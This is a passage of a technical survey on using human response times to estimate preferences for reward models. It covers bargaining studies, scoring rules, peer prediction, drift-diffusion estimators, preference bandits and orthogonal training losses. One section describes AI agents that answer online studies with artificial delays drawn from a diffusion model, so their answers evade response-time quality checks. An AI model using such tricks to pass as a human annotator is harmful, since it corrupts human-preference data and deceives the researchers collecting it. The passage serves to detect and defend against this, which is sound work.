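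Ninety people played two versions of the game, one in which the seller saw immediately when the buyer had decided and one in which the time stayed hidden. In a second experiment, 66 people bargained with hidden times and then set new prices for buyers from those games, with each buyer's response time shown in writing.

In every condition, buyers took longer to reject offers that would have earned them more. Of the 66 sellers who saw written times, 57 tended to ask for more after slower rejections. They earned 14.1 units on average, compared with 11.6 for sellers who were rejected without seeing the time.

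Buyers manipulated their timing only in the second half of the first experiment, when they decided faster if sellers could see their response times. Even then, their times reflected how good the offer was. People who started with visible times showed little sign of using or hiding them. Those who got visible times second had just played without them, and one changed line in the instructions pointed out the difference. An annotation company that announces halfway through a project that it now analyzes response times might draw attention to them in the same way. It would be safer to say so at the start and promise that times don't affect pay.

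Hiding hesitation can distort choices as well as response times. Konovalov and Krajbich analyze a simplified game in which a buyer knows immediately whether the voucher is worth more than the price, but needs time to work out its exact value. Taking that time would show the seller that she is interested. With the experiment's payoffs, the game has an equilibrium in which everyone answers quickly, and buyers who would profit from the first offer reject it 46 percent of the time. Real buyers didn't go that far, but an annotator who hurries to look decisive will also choose more randomly. Annotators paid by the hour can wait without choosing less accurately, so hourly pay may distort times more than the wish to look decisive does.

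Response times varied with the size of the offer even among experienced traders, who might be expected to hide their hesitation better than students. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, analyzed 1.02 million exchanges on eBay, where sellers had 48 hours to answer an offer. The median time to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 as offers rose from 20 to 100 percent of the list price. The median time to reject rose from 1.3 hours to 1.8 as offers rose from almost nothing to 70 percent.

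The researchers then made 3,586 offers of their own on trading cards, varying the amounts to check that the offer itself caused the difference. Sellers again accepted higher offers faster. The slowdown in rejections was about the same size as before, but with only 644 rejections it could have been due to chance.

Sellers could have concealed their hesitation by having eBay automatically accept offers above a set price or reject offers below one, but 62 percent set no such limits. Their response times stayed informative even though they had a reason to hide their hesitation. It is unclear how hard they tried to hide it, because buyers could always see the times and there was no comparison condition in which the times were hidden. More experienced sellers decided faster, but this could reflect practice as easily as concealment.

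The pattern was much weaker for individual sellers. Of the 1,127 sellers with enough recorded answers, 69 percent were faster to accept higher offers, but only 53 percent were slower to reject them. A company that judges individual annotators by their times would be relying on this weaker pattern.

### Paying for honest confidence

A company can reward honest confidence when it can check who was right. Suppose an annotator reports confidence c that she picked the working database answer, and an engineer later runs both. The company pays her 1 − (1 − c)² dollars if she was right and 1 − c² dollars if she was wrong. If her true confidence is p, she expects to earn

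1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when c = p, so she expects the most money when she reports her true confidence. Such a payment formula is called a *proper scoring rule*. If her true confidence is 60 percent, she expects 76 cents by reporting it and 60 cents by claiming certainty. Claiming 70 percent costs her only a cent, so the rule does little to discourage slight exaggeration. Someone who dislikes risk may also report closer to 50 percent to make the two payments more equal. The company can avoid this by using the formula to set her chance of winning a fixed prize, since she then wants the highest chance however she feels about risk.

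No formula of this kind works for the thank-you notes, because nobody can check which one she prefers. If the company compares her choice with an expert's, it pays her for estimating how likely the expert is to agree with her. The company can instead ask her to predict something it can later observe.

The most direct substitute is her own choice when the pair comes up again. The company asks how likely she is to repeat her first choice and applies the scoring rule to the result. But she controls the result. If she picks one of the two notes 60 percent of the time, she will agree with herself 52 percent of the time, and an honest prediction will earn her 75 cents on average. She can earn the full dollar by predicting 100 percent, then remembering her first choice and repeating it.

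The company could instead ask her what share of her colleagues will choose the same answer, since she can't control their choices so easily. But this measures how popular she thinks her preference is. A person with unusual taste may be certain that she prefers the blunt answer and correctly predict that only 30 percent of her colleagues will agree. Neither kind of prediction would separate the thank-you notes from the database answers, since choices split 60–40 on both.

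*Peer prediction* pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's, without needing a known right answer. In the simplest version, an annotator earns money when her answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. If 70 percent of her colleagues prefer the friendly answer and she prefers the blunt one, she will match 30 percent of the time if she is honest and 70 percent if she lies.

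More careful bonus schemes take how often an annotator's choices match her colleagues' on the same pair and subtract how often they match on unrelated pairs, so that always clicking on the left earns nothing. These schemes can reward honesty when an annotator's own preference is her best clue to what others prefer, but not when she already knows what the majority prefers. A shared shortcut can also earn more than honesty. Suppose honest annotators split 70–30 on every pair and the software randomizes which response appears on the left. Two of them will match 58 percent of the time on the same pair and 50 percent on unrelated pairs, for a bonus of 8 points. If everyone picks the longer response instead, they match 100 percent of the time on the same pair and still 50 percent on unrelated pairs, which raises the bonus to 50 points.

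For matters of taste, a flat payment for the rating is probably better because it gives annotators no reason to lie, though it also gives them no reason to think carefully.

### Answers produced by software

An annotator paid per item can save even more time by having a language model do the comparison. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of participants recruited through Prolific tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, and clicking on one of two answers is less work than writing one, so the rate for annotation could be quite different. When an annotator pastes both answers into a chatbot, her response time measures how long the copying and the chatbot took, and the recorded preference comes from the chatbot.

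Software can also do the whole task alone. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that existing checks were meant for inattentive people, while AI agents can navigate a website and give plausible survey answers in seconds. A minimum response time stops an agent that answers in three seconds, but its operator can add a delay. The operator could even draw the delays from a drift-diffusion model, so that they are longer when the agent scores the two answers about equally. The analyst would then find the expected relation between response time and preference strength, but the preferences would be the software's.

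Plausible response times are weak evidence that a person was paying attention. Implausible times, such as three seconds for a 400-word pair or an identical delay every time, still reveal careless automation. To find out whether a person made the choices, a company needs other evidence, such as verified identities or answers from a sample of supervised sessions to compare with the unsupervised ones.

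### Checks that do not penalize slow, honest work

Hidden repeats can expose random clicking without using times, but the company has to choose pairs on which an attentive annotator would be consistent. Someone clicking at random repeats a choice 50 percent of the time. If an attentive annotator's choices on a pair split 60–40, she repeats her choice only 52 percent of the time, so repeating such a pair is almost useless for measuring effort. On a pair where she would choose the same option 95 percent of the time, she repeats her choice 90.5 percent of the time. Swapping the sides on the second showing also exposes anyone who always clicks on the left.

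Very consistent answers don't prove that a person chose carefully, because people often change their minds about a pair and software may not. An account that repeats every choice on pairs that other annotators find close is worth checking.

Companies can also check attention with pairs that have a known large difference, such as one where an answer is in the wrong language. If attentive annotators get 98 percent of these right and the company allows two mistakes in ten, it will wrongly flag about one attentive annotator in a thousand, and about 5 percent of random clickers will pass. The difference should be obvious to anyone who looks. A destructive command buried two-thirds of the way down an answer tests skill as well as attention, so a careful annotator could miss it without cheating.

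Neither check suits a chatbot whose users compare answers to their own questions, since the company can't choose the questions or ask users to repeat them. For this case, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If fully attentive users would prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, prefers it with probability

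1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Choices alone don't determine both a user's attentiveness η and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or could be clicking almost at random with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it by having experts label a few dozen comparisons. With 50 labels and a true value of 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the estimate were 67 percent, a user who picks the stronger model 55 percent of the time would seem to have an attentiveness of 0.3, but if it were 53 percent, she would seem fully attentive. Users who ask easy questions that both models answer well will also look careless, so a company would need to group users by the kind of question they ask.

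When the company changes how it pays annotators, it can measure how much incentives affect response times. It should switch a randomly chosen group first and compare it with the rest, because practice makes everyone faster. Suppose the group moves from pay per item to pay per hour and its decision times rise. The annotators are probably taking more care if they also make fewer mistakes on checkable pairs of medium difficulty, but they may only be waiting if their accuracy stays the same.

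The company can also compare how long annotators take on pairs with a known large difference and on pairs that careful readers have judged equal. If all annotators add the same wait to every answer, the gap between the two times stays the same, and the times still carry information about preference strength. If the gap disappears, the company should stop using the times but can keep the choices.

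## Estimating utilities from choices and times in a preference bandit

A team that trusts its response times can use them to estimate utilities and to decide which comparison to show next. Li and colleagues do both in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. In their version of a preference bandit, the software has a fixed time budget, such as 150 seconds, to find one person's favorite among a known set of options. It shows her pairs, records her choices and response times, and deducts each response time from the budget. When the budget runs out, it names one option as her favorite, and the researchers measure how often it is wrong.

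Each option has a list of features, such as how sweet and how salty a snack is. The person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features, and the software has to learn her weights, θ. It can therefore use her answer about one pair to learn about other pairs with the same features. If nothing is known about the options, each can have a feature of its own, and θ is then the list of utilities. Li and colleagues set signal quality to 1 for every pair and assume the person's boundary a never changes.

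### The estimator

Let c be +1 if the person chooses the first option and −1 if she chooses the second. The mean final evidence is then a times the mean choice. As in the derivation of the diffusion formulas, it also equals the drift u times the mean decision time, so

mean choice / mean decision time = u / a.

The ratio is large when someone chooses consistently and quickly. Suppose a person sees the same two snacks ten times and picks the first one nine times. Her decision times are 0.4, 1.3, 0.2, 0.7, 2.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.4 seconds, which total 8 seconds. If each choice of the first snack counts as +1 and each choice of the second as −1, her choices add up to 9 − 1 = 8, so the estimate of u/a is 8/8 = 1. An analyst who ignored the times would use the log-odds, ln(9) = 2.20, as an estimate of 2au. Getting u from either number requires knowing a, but either is enough to rank the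 options for one person whose boundary stays the same.

If she had picked the first snack all ten times, the log-odds would be infinite, and her choices would put no upper limit on how much she prefers it. The ratio would still be finite, at 1.25 if the ten decisions took 8 seconds in total and 2.5 if they took 4.

With several pairs, Li and colleagues compute the ratio r for each pair and fit the weights by least squares. If x is the difference between the two options' features and n is the number of answers for the pair, the estimate of θ/a is the list of weights w that minimizes

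Σ n · (r − x·w)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. This is an ordinary linear regression, which a computer can solve almost instantly between two questions. Fitting a full diffusion model usually takes much heavier computation.

However, the ratio needs several answers per pair. A single choice after 0.1 seconds gives a ratio of 10 or −10. If u and a are both 1, the ratio from a single answer averages 1.68 instead of 1, because very fast answers raise the average more than slow ones lower it. The error is proportionally larger for weak preferences. A drift of 0.2 gives 0.36 on average, while a drift of 3 gives 3.99. Adding more pairs doesn't remove this error if each pair appears only once, as is common in the datasets used to train language models.

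### How much the times add

*Fisher information* measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. With n answers, the smallest achievable standard error is about 1/√(n × information per answer). The calculation below assumes the boundary is known and equal to 1.

A choice by itself carries 1 − tanh²(u) units of information about u. For a choice and a decision time together, the formula for their joint distribution in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, by Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, makes the probability of choosing c at time t proportional to

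exp(cu − u²t/2),

apart from a factor that doesn't depend on u. The logarithm is cu − u²t/2, and its second derivative with respect to u is −t. The information is therefore the mean decision time, tanh(u)/u.

| Drift u | Information from a choice | Information from choice and time | Answers for a standard error of 0.1, choices only | Same, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 104 | 101 |
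| 1 | 0.420 | 0.762 | 238 | 131 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.482 | 1,415 | 207 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.332 | 10,136 | 301 |

At a drift of 3, an analyst who ignores response times needs more than 30 times as many answers as one who uses them, because the person almost always picks the same option and each further choice adds little information. At a drift of 0.2, using response times saves three answers out of 104. Response times therefore help least for pairs with drifts near zero, such as the thank-you notes and the database answers.

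No other measurement of the evidence could improve on this. Even if an experimenter could watch the evidence move from start to finish, only its endpoint, which the choice reveals, and the time it took to get there, which is the decision time, would help estimate the drift.

How much response times add to choices depends on how cautious the person is. At a drift of 3, raising the boundary from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the information in choices alone from 0.045 to 0.001, because a very careful person makes almost no mistakes. The information in choices and times together rises from 0.15 to 0.50.

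Li and colleagues point out that easy pairs also use less of the time budget. When the estimate uses response times, each second of decision time gives the same amount of information whether the pair is easy or hard. But the budget also includes non-decision time. If that takes 0.6 seconds per answer and one time unit is a second, a near-tie with a drift of 0.2 gives 0.62 units of information per second and an easy pair with a drift of 3 gives 0.36. For long texts, reading takes most of the budget in either case, so quick decisions save little time.

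These figures describe the best possible use of the times, which the least-squares estimator doesn't always achieve. It gives equal weight to answers about easy pairs and near-ties, although an easy pair's ratio is less precise. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimator's variance, but the limit treats every pair as only as informative as the least informative pair in the set. If the drifts range from 0 to 3, every pair counts as 0.332, less than the 0.961 that choices alone provide at a drift of 0.2. The limit therefore doesn't show that times help for every set of pairs, and Li and colleagues say times may not help when the boundary is low.

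### Narrowing down the options

Li and colleagues adapted an existing bandit algorithm, Generalized Successive Elimination, to choose which pairs to show. The algorithm works in phases, and at the end of each phase it drops the options that look worst. The setting η determines how many it drops. The steps below use one of their cases, in which a person compares each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, η is 6, and the budget is 150 seconds.

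1. The algorithm divides the budget evenly between phases. It needs enough phases to get from 17 snacks to one by keeping a sixth each time, which here means two. Each phase gets 75 seconds, less a buffer of 10 seconds in case the last answer runs over.
2. It works out how often to show each pair. The aim is to make the largest uncertainty about the difference between any two remaining options as small as possible. Since each snack has its own utility here, the best plan is to show all 17 equally often.
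3. It draws pairs at random with these frequencies until the 65 seconds are gone. If an answer takes 1.3 seconds on average, that gives 50 answers, or about three per snack.
4. It estimates the utilities from the answers in this phase.
5. It keeps the top sixth, rounded up, which is three snacks.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 with the three remaining snacks. Each now gets about 17 answers, and the algorithm recommends the one with the highest estimate.

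After three answers per snack, a person will probably have preferred several snacks to the reference every time. Response times can rank these snacks against each other even though the choices are identical, and a good ranking at this point keeps the best snack from being dropped.

With the more usual η = 2, the algorithm would narrow 17 snacks to 9, 5, 3, 2 and then 1 over five phases. More phases let it concentrate on the leading options sooner, but leave less time for each decision about what to drop. Li and colleagues found that the choice of η could matter a great deal. They suggest this may be because answers take a random amount of time, whereas earlier work assumed that every question takes the same amount.

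Choices carry more information when two options have close utilities, so an algorithm that uses only choices could benefit from showing close pairs. Li and colleagues therefore also tested a "hard-query" plan, which shows pairs more often when their estimated utilities are close. ("Hard" here refers to a small utility difference, not to difficulty.) But the plan selects close pairs using estimates that are still poor, and close pairs take longer to answer.

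Real difficulty can lead any of these versions to drop the best option. Suppose one option beats the reference by 3 units but is hard to evaluate, with a signal quality of 0.2, while another beats it by 1 unit and has a signal quality of 1. Their drifts are 0.6 and 1, so the algorithm ranks the second option higher. A larger budget makes the algorithm more likely to drop the better option.

### Tests with simulated people

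Li and colleagues first tested the estimators on artificial problems with ten random options and five features. Each method received 50 answers, and the researchers varied the boundary and the size of the utility differences. They averaged the results over ten problems with 200 simulations each. Larger differences should make the best option easier to find, and they did when the estimator used times. With choices alone, performance improved at first but got worse as the differences became large, because nearly all the choices became predictable. The hard-query plan delayed this decline, but the researchers had given it the true utilities to identify close pairs.

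They then used three datasets that psychologists had collected. For each participant, they fitted a diffusion model to the recorded choices and times and used it to simulate new answers.

| Task | Participants | Options per participant | Mean boundary | Mean non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles, each with an equal chance of two foods | 42 | 31 to 95 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
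| Comparing a snack with a fixed reference snack | 31 | 17 | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
| Choosing between two snacks | 39 | 21 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

In the last task, the 21 options are the possible ratings from −10 to 10, not individual snacks. The researchers ran six versions of the algorithm 300 times for each participant and budget. Five of the versions used the plan in step 2, which treats all pairs as equally informative.

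| Version | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Ratio | Choices and decision times |
| Ratio, non-decision time unknown | Choices and whole response times |
| Logistic regression | Choices only |
| Logistic regression with hard-query plan | Choices only, with more questions about close pairs |
| Log-odds of each pair | Choices only |
| Ratio combined with log-odds | Choices and decision times |

The appendix plots the distribution of error rates across participants for each version and budget. The ratio consistently made fewer errors than logistic regression in all three tasks, and both did better than the hard-query plan. The two versions based on the log-odds of each pair were less reliable than the ratio. One likely reason is that the log-odds are infinite after unanimous choices, so the researchers replaced a proportion of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n). This turns three unanimous answers into log-odds of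 1.6 and ten into 2.9, so a snack's score depends partly on how often it happened to come up.

All of these gains come from simulated response times. Every simulated person had a constant boundary, the same signal quality for every pair, a fixed non-decision time and no distractions. Under these conditions, the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time equals u/a exactly. The tests don't measure how much accuracy the estimator loses when people don't behave like the model.

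The researchers also tuned η separately for each version in the two snack tasks, using simulations of the same participants. This treated every version equally, but a shop could not tune the algorithm on a new customer in advance.

Recorded response times provide some evidence for the model behind the estimator. Li and colleagues report that Clithero (2018), who collected the data with the reference snack, fitted a diffusion model to people's answers and used it to predict their choices between pairs of other snacks. Its predictions were more accurate than a logit model's. However, he estimated the model with slower Bayesian methods and did not use a bandit.

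### Unknown non-decision time and distraction

Li and colleagues assume that each person's non-decision time is known and can be subtracted from the response time. When they used the whole response time instead, the algorithm performed about as well. The task with the reference snack illustrates why. With that task's average boundary of 1.10 and non-decision time of 0.37 seconds, drifts of 1, 2 and 3 should give ratios of 0.91, 1.82 and 2.73 with the subtraction, and 0.64, 1.08 and 1.36 without it. Without the subtraction, the ratios for strong preferences are closer together but stay in the same order, and the algorithm needs only the order to decide which snacks to keep.

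This reasoning depends on non-decision time being the same for every pair. Suppose an annotator compares answers of different lengths with a reference answer. One comparison takes 30 seconds to read and has a drift of 1, while another takes 120 seconds and has a drift of 3. With a boundary of 1 and time units of 10 seconds, the ratio computed from whole response times is less than half as large for the second comparison as for the first, although the preference is three times as strong. The simulations therefore give no reason to skip the separate reading screens described earlier.

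Li and colleagues warn that collecting reliable response-time data requires people to focus on the task, which is hard to ensure in crowdsourced work such as annotation for language models. In the example with ten answers, a single ten-second interruption raises the total time from 8 to 18 seconds and lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.44. They suggest tracking eye movements to detect lapses in attention, which may be practical in a laboratory but would be a lot to ask of people who annotate text at home.

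### Estimators that make other assumptions

The *EZ-diffusion model* of Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman (2007) is the simple form of the DDM used so far. Its formulas also give the variance of the decision times, which offers another way to estimate the drift. With P for the share of choices of the first option, L for their log-odds and V for the variance of the response times, solving the formulas for u gives

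u⁴ = L · (P − 1/2 − L · P(1 − P)) / V.

For the ten answers above, P is 0.9, L is 2.20 and V is 0.371, so u is about 1.05. The boundary is L/(2u), which is also about 1.05. Adding a constant non-decision time to every answer doesn't change the variance, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. If each answer took 0.6 seconds longer, this estimate would stay at 1.05, while the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.57.

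The method is less accurate when non-decision time varies, because V includes that variation. For the slow reader described earlier, whose reading times had a standard deviation of 12 seconds, most of V would come from reading. Distraction causes a similar error, and the ten-second interruption lowers the estimate from 1.05 to 0.43. The version that Li and colleagues tested under Wagenmakers's name used only the log-odds formula and no response times, so its weaker results aren't evidence against the variance-based method.

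The combined version in their test builds on work by Chiong and colleagues (2024). Half the log-odds estimates au and the ratio estimates u/a, so the boundary a cancels when they are multiplied and their product estimates u². For the ten answers, half the log-odds is 1.10 and the ratio is 1, and the square root of their product is again 1.05.

This is useful if a person's caution changes from pair to pair. Suppose she is more careful with expensive options and has a boundary of 1.5 and a drift of 1.2 for an expensive one, but a boundary of 1 and a drift of 1 for a cheap one. The ratio gives 0.8 and 1, which ranks the options in the wrong order, while the combined estimator gives 1.2 and 1. The simulations couldn't show this advantage because each simulated person's boundary was constant.

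Chiong and colleagues developed their model for an online advertising company, using recorded data on people who saw an advertisement before making a decision. According to Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, Chiong and colleagues argue that including response times leads to systematically different estimates from those of a standard logit model. Response times can therefore affect conclusions outside the laboratory, but different estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

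A weighted sum of features can also be too simple to describe utility. If someone likes exactly one spoonful of sugar in her coffee, neither a positive nor a negative weight on sugar describes her taste. Shvartsman and colleagues (2024) instead use a *Gaussian process*, which assumes only that similar options tend to have similar utilities. It can represent a preference that rises and then falls, and it gives the uncertainty of each estimate. They fit it to choices and response times using moment matching, which approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one that has the same mean and other summary values. Li and colleagues note that this work estimates utilities but doesn't choose which questions to ask, and suggest adding it to a bandit.

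*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) models response times directly, for example with a gamma distribution, instead of deriving them from a diffusion process. It assumes that they get longer as the options get closer in value. This avoids committing to a particular account of how people weigh options, but the analyst has to specify how quickly times shorten as the difference in value grows. In a diffusion model, this follows from the drift and boundary.

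### A general method and a test on recorded times

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan start from the same ratio but avoid calculating it for each pair. For every answer, their loss is

(t/2) · g² − c · g,

where g is the model's prediction of mean choice divided by mean decision time. For the ten answers to one pair, the total loss is 4g² − 8g, which is lowest at g = 1, as before. When each pair appears only once, a model can still learn from the losses across many pairs, and the upward error from averaging single ratios doesn't arise.

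With several pairs, the two methods weight the data differently. Suppose a person answers two pairs ten times each, taking 8 seconds in total on the first and 3 on the second. Least squares weights the pairs equally, while this loss gives the first 8/3 times as much weight as the second. This matches the information in the answers, which is equal to mean decision time. If the simple DDM is correct and the boundary is known, minimizing the loss finds the drifts that make the recorded choices and times most likely.

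The method also works if the evidence starts closer to one boundary than the other, as long as the starting point averages to zero. The mean final evidence is then still u times the mean decision time, so the ratio doesn't change. An annotator who leans towards whatever appears on the left satisfies this condition if the software randomizes the sides. Maximum likelihood would require knowing how the starting points vary, and even then the calculation can be intractable.

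For utilities that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the expected squared error of the estimated drifts shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. This holds even if some features always change together. For example, if longer responses always contain more examples, nobody can tell whether the annotator likes the length or the examples, but the model can still predict her preferences between such responses. For more complicated utilities, the guaranteed rate is closer to 1/√n.

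Logistic regression on choices can also achieve the 1/n rate, so the rate isn't in itself an advantage of using times. But the standard guarantee for logistic regression weakens when nearly all choices are predictable, for the same reason that the information in choices falls to 0.010 at a drift of 3.

Other researchers have built on the same ratio. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) fixes the boundary at one half, which makes the ratio equal 2u, and uses this ratio to adapt a model to new people from examples of their answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* develops losses for training neural reward models.

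Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, unlike Li and colleagues, tested their method on recorded times. These came from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Amasino and colleagues (2019) asked 100 people to choose between an amount of money now and ten dollars later. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan compared three models, using 100 choices per person for training and about 40 for testing.

| Model | Wrong predictions |
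|---|---|
| DDM, choices and times | 6.3% |
| DDM, choices only | 7.5% |
| Race model, choices and times | 12.2% |

The race model's poor result shows that response times don't help much if the model connecting them to preferences fits badly. This model is related to the ones other researchers used for confidence and fatigue.

Adding response times to the DDM removed about one error in six, which for a single person means about 2.5 mistakes in 40 predictions instead of 3. A large improvement was unlikely because the model had only two weights per person, one for money and one for delay, and 100 choices alone are enough to estimate them fairly well. Li and colleagues simulated problems with up to 21 unknown weights and much less data per weight, so their gains could be larger. Nobody has yet checked this by running their bandit with people.

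The same experiment also suggests that the model describes response times imperfectly. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan report that 95 percent of recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, and they regard this as accurate. But if the fitted DDM were exactly right, at least 17 percent should have fallen outside that range, so the real times varied less than the model predicted. This may be because their model has no non-decision time, so it treats the steady part of each response, such as reading the amounts and pressing a key, as part of a much more variable weighing process.

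## Training reward models on choices and response times

A preference bandit asks one person about a small set of options and can repeat a pair as often as needed. Companies collecting data for reward models might instead gather 10,000 pairs of answers to thousands of different questions and split them among 200 annotators, with only one annotator judging each pair. Each pair then has one choice and one response time, and the ratio of choice to response time is too high on average.

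The reward model is a neural network that takes an answer and returns a score. It has to learn what makes people prefer one text to another, using thousands of unrelated pairs. Annotators differ in reading speed, caution and taste, so the same response time can indicate a strong preference in one person and a weak one in another.

### How errors in predicted times reach the reward model

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis make up for the lack of repeated responses to each pair by training a network to predict the mean decision time for any pair. They then use its predictions to train the reward model. They assume a simple DDM in which the drift equals the utility difference and the boundary is 1.

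Let c be +1 if the annotator chose the first option and −1 if she chose the second. Let r be the difference between the reward model's scores for the two options, and t̂ the predicted mean decision time. The simplest loss for one answer is

(c − r · t̂)².

Over many similar pairs, this loss is lowest when r equals the mean choice divided by t̂, which is the ratio from the bandit with a predicted time in place of the measured average. At a drift of 1, the mean choice and the mean decision time are both 0.762, so a perfect prediction gives r = 1. If the network predicts 0.914, which is 20 percent too long, r is 0.833. If the network overestimates the times only for long texts, the reward model will understate preferences between long texts and estimate the others correctly.

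The annotator's own response time only helps train the network that predicts t̂. It doesn't appear in this loss, so a quick choice and a slow one have the same effect on the reward model.

### The orthogonal loss

Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses the recorded decision time t and a rough first estimate r₀ of the score difference:

(c − (t − t̂) · r₀ − r · t̂)²

Suppose the true drift is u and the true mean decision time is m. The mean choice is then u · m, and the loss is lowest at a value of r whose error is

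r − u = (r₀ − u) · (t̂ − m) / t̂.

The two errors multiply. With the same prediction of 0.914 and a rough estimate of 1.2 instead of 1, r is wrong by 0.2 × 0.167, or about 0.03, compared with 0.17 under the simple loss. If either r₀ or t̂ is exactly right, an error in the other doesn't affect the result. Statisticians call a loss *Neyman-orthogonal* when small errors in such preliminary estimates have no first-order effect on the final estimate.

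Rearranging the loss shows what the reward model learns from each answer. It amounts to a least-squares fit, with weight t̂², to the target

r₀ + (c − t · r₀) / t̂.

The table gives the targets when r₀ is 1 and t̂ is 0.762.

| Answer | Target with simple loss | Target with orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|
| First option after 0.3 time units | 1.31 | 1.92 |
| First option after 1.5 time units | 1.31 | 0.34 |
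| Second option after 0.3 time units | −1.31 | −0.71 |
| Second option after 1.5 time units | −1.31 | −2.28 |

A slow answer lowers the target whichever option the annotator picked, because evidence with a drift of 1 should have reached the upper boundary sooner. Distractions can therefore badly distort training. If she takes a phone call and chooses the first option after 10 time units, the target is −10.8, and the reward model is trained as if her choice were strong evidence that she prefers the second. Sawarni and colleagues cap each decision time at a large constant for part of their theory, and a cap would be sensible in practice too.

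The fit has two stages:

1. Split the comparisons into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a rough reward model on the choices alone, with the usual logistic loss. Its score differences are r₀.
3. Still on the first half, train a second network to predict decision times. Its predictions are t̂. Alternatively, skip this network and calculate t̂ as tanh(r₀)/r₀, the DDM's formula for the mean decision time.
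4. On the second half, train the final reward model with the orthogonal loss, keeping r₀ and t̂ fixed.

Splitting the data keeps the final model from fitting the same noise as the preliminary models. To avoid wasting half the data, a team can divide it into several parts and use each part in turn for step 4.

The preliminary models can learn fairly slowly. With 10,000 answers, sampling error is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If r₀ and t̂ each have an error of about 0.1, the product of their errors is also about 0.01. The proof therefore requires the preliminary errors to shrink somewhat faster than one over the fourth root of the number of answers.

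### What the theory promises

For utilities that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues derive how much the estimated weights vary from one dataset to the next. With a single weight, n answers and feature differences x, the variance is

mean(m³x²) / (n · mean(m²x²)²),

where the means run over the pairs in the dataset. Choices alone give

1 / (n · mean((1 − tanh²(u)) · x²)).

Suppose the true weight is 1, half of the pairs have a drift of 0.2 and half have a drift of 3. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,570 answers with choices alone and about 69 with the orthogonal loss. As utility differences grow, the variance from choices alone increases exponentially, while the variance from the orthogonal loss increases only linearly. The formula averages over the pairs a company has, whereas the guarantee for the bandit estimator treated every pair as the least informative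 one.

Like the orthogonal loss, the loss from the general framework of Echenique, Fallah and Jordan provides this benefit and works with single answers and neural networks. In the same example, it needs about 66 answers and doesn't require a rough reward model or predicted times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* compares the orthogonal loss experimentally with the logistic loss and the simple squared loss, which are weaker alternatives.

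The protection covers errors in r₀ and t̂ but not in the recorded times, a gap that matters for text. The loss used by Sawarni and colleagues suggests that a mistake about non-decision time has a first-order effect, although they state that the effect is only second-order. Suppose the software subtracts too little reading time, so that every recorded decision time is 0.1 units too long. The time network learns the same mistake, the correction term averages out to zero, and r becomes 0.762/0.862, or 0.88, at a drift of 1. With a mistake of 0.05, r is 0.94. Halving the mistake therefore roughly halves the error, while a second-order error would fall to a quarter. The error is largest for strong preferences. At a drift of 3, a mistake of 0.1 gives an estimate of 2.30.

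### Tests on simulated times

Sawarni and colleagues tested the losses with neural networks, using random networks as the true utility functions and simulating choices and response times from the DDM. In one experiment they generated 2,000 pairs at each of several boundaries. The orthogonal loss in this experiment was a variant that doesn't require knowing the boundary. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated utilities.

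| Boundary | Choices only | Simple loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |

More caution makes choices more predictable, so a model trained on choices alone gets worse, while one trained with the orthogonal loss barely does. The researchers also measured *regret*, the utility lost by always taking the option with the higher estimated score. The two losses that use times had almost equal regret. At a boundary of 2.5, regret was 0.376 with choices only, 0.317 with the simple loss and 0.309 with the orthogonal one. At a boundary of 0.5, it was 0.298 with choices only and 0.254 with either loss that uses times. Most of the improvement in decisions came from using times at all, and the orthogonal loss's correction mainly helped estimate the strength of preferences.

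Their largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 examples of images that software generated from written prompts. The prompts and images were real, but the choices and response times were simulated. To simulate them, the researchers treated PickScore, an existing model that scores how well an image suits a prompt, as the true utility function and ran a DDM on the difference between two scores. They then trained a four-layer network on numerical summaries of the prompts and images and tested it on 10,000 further pairs. The orthogonal loss gave lower error and lower regret than either alternative across training set sizes.

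This shows that a network can learn a fairly complicated utility function from one choice and one response time per pair, if the times follow the DDM. It doesn't test whether people's response times follow the DDM when they compare images. Every simulated comparison had the same signal quality, so no pair was hard to compare in the way the database answers are.

### Ranking comparisons by speed

*ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes much less about response times, only that within a stratum, faster answers tend to come with stronger preferences. It doesn't assume a DDM or any formula connecting seconds to utility.

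Suppose one annotator judges four pairs of similar length in one session. After each pair, the software lists the chosen answer first, so that the correct score difference is always positive. It sorts the four comparisons from fastest to slowest and places an artificial fifth item, the *anchor*, at the bottom, with a fixed score difference of 0. The last column gives score differences that a reward model might assign during training.

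| Rank | Comparison | Decision time | Score difference |
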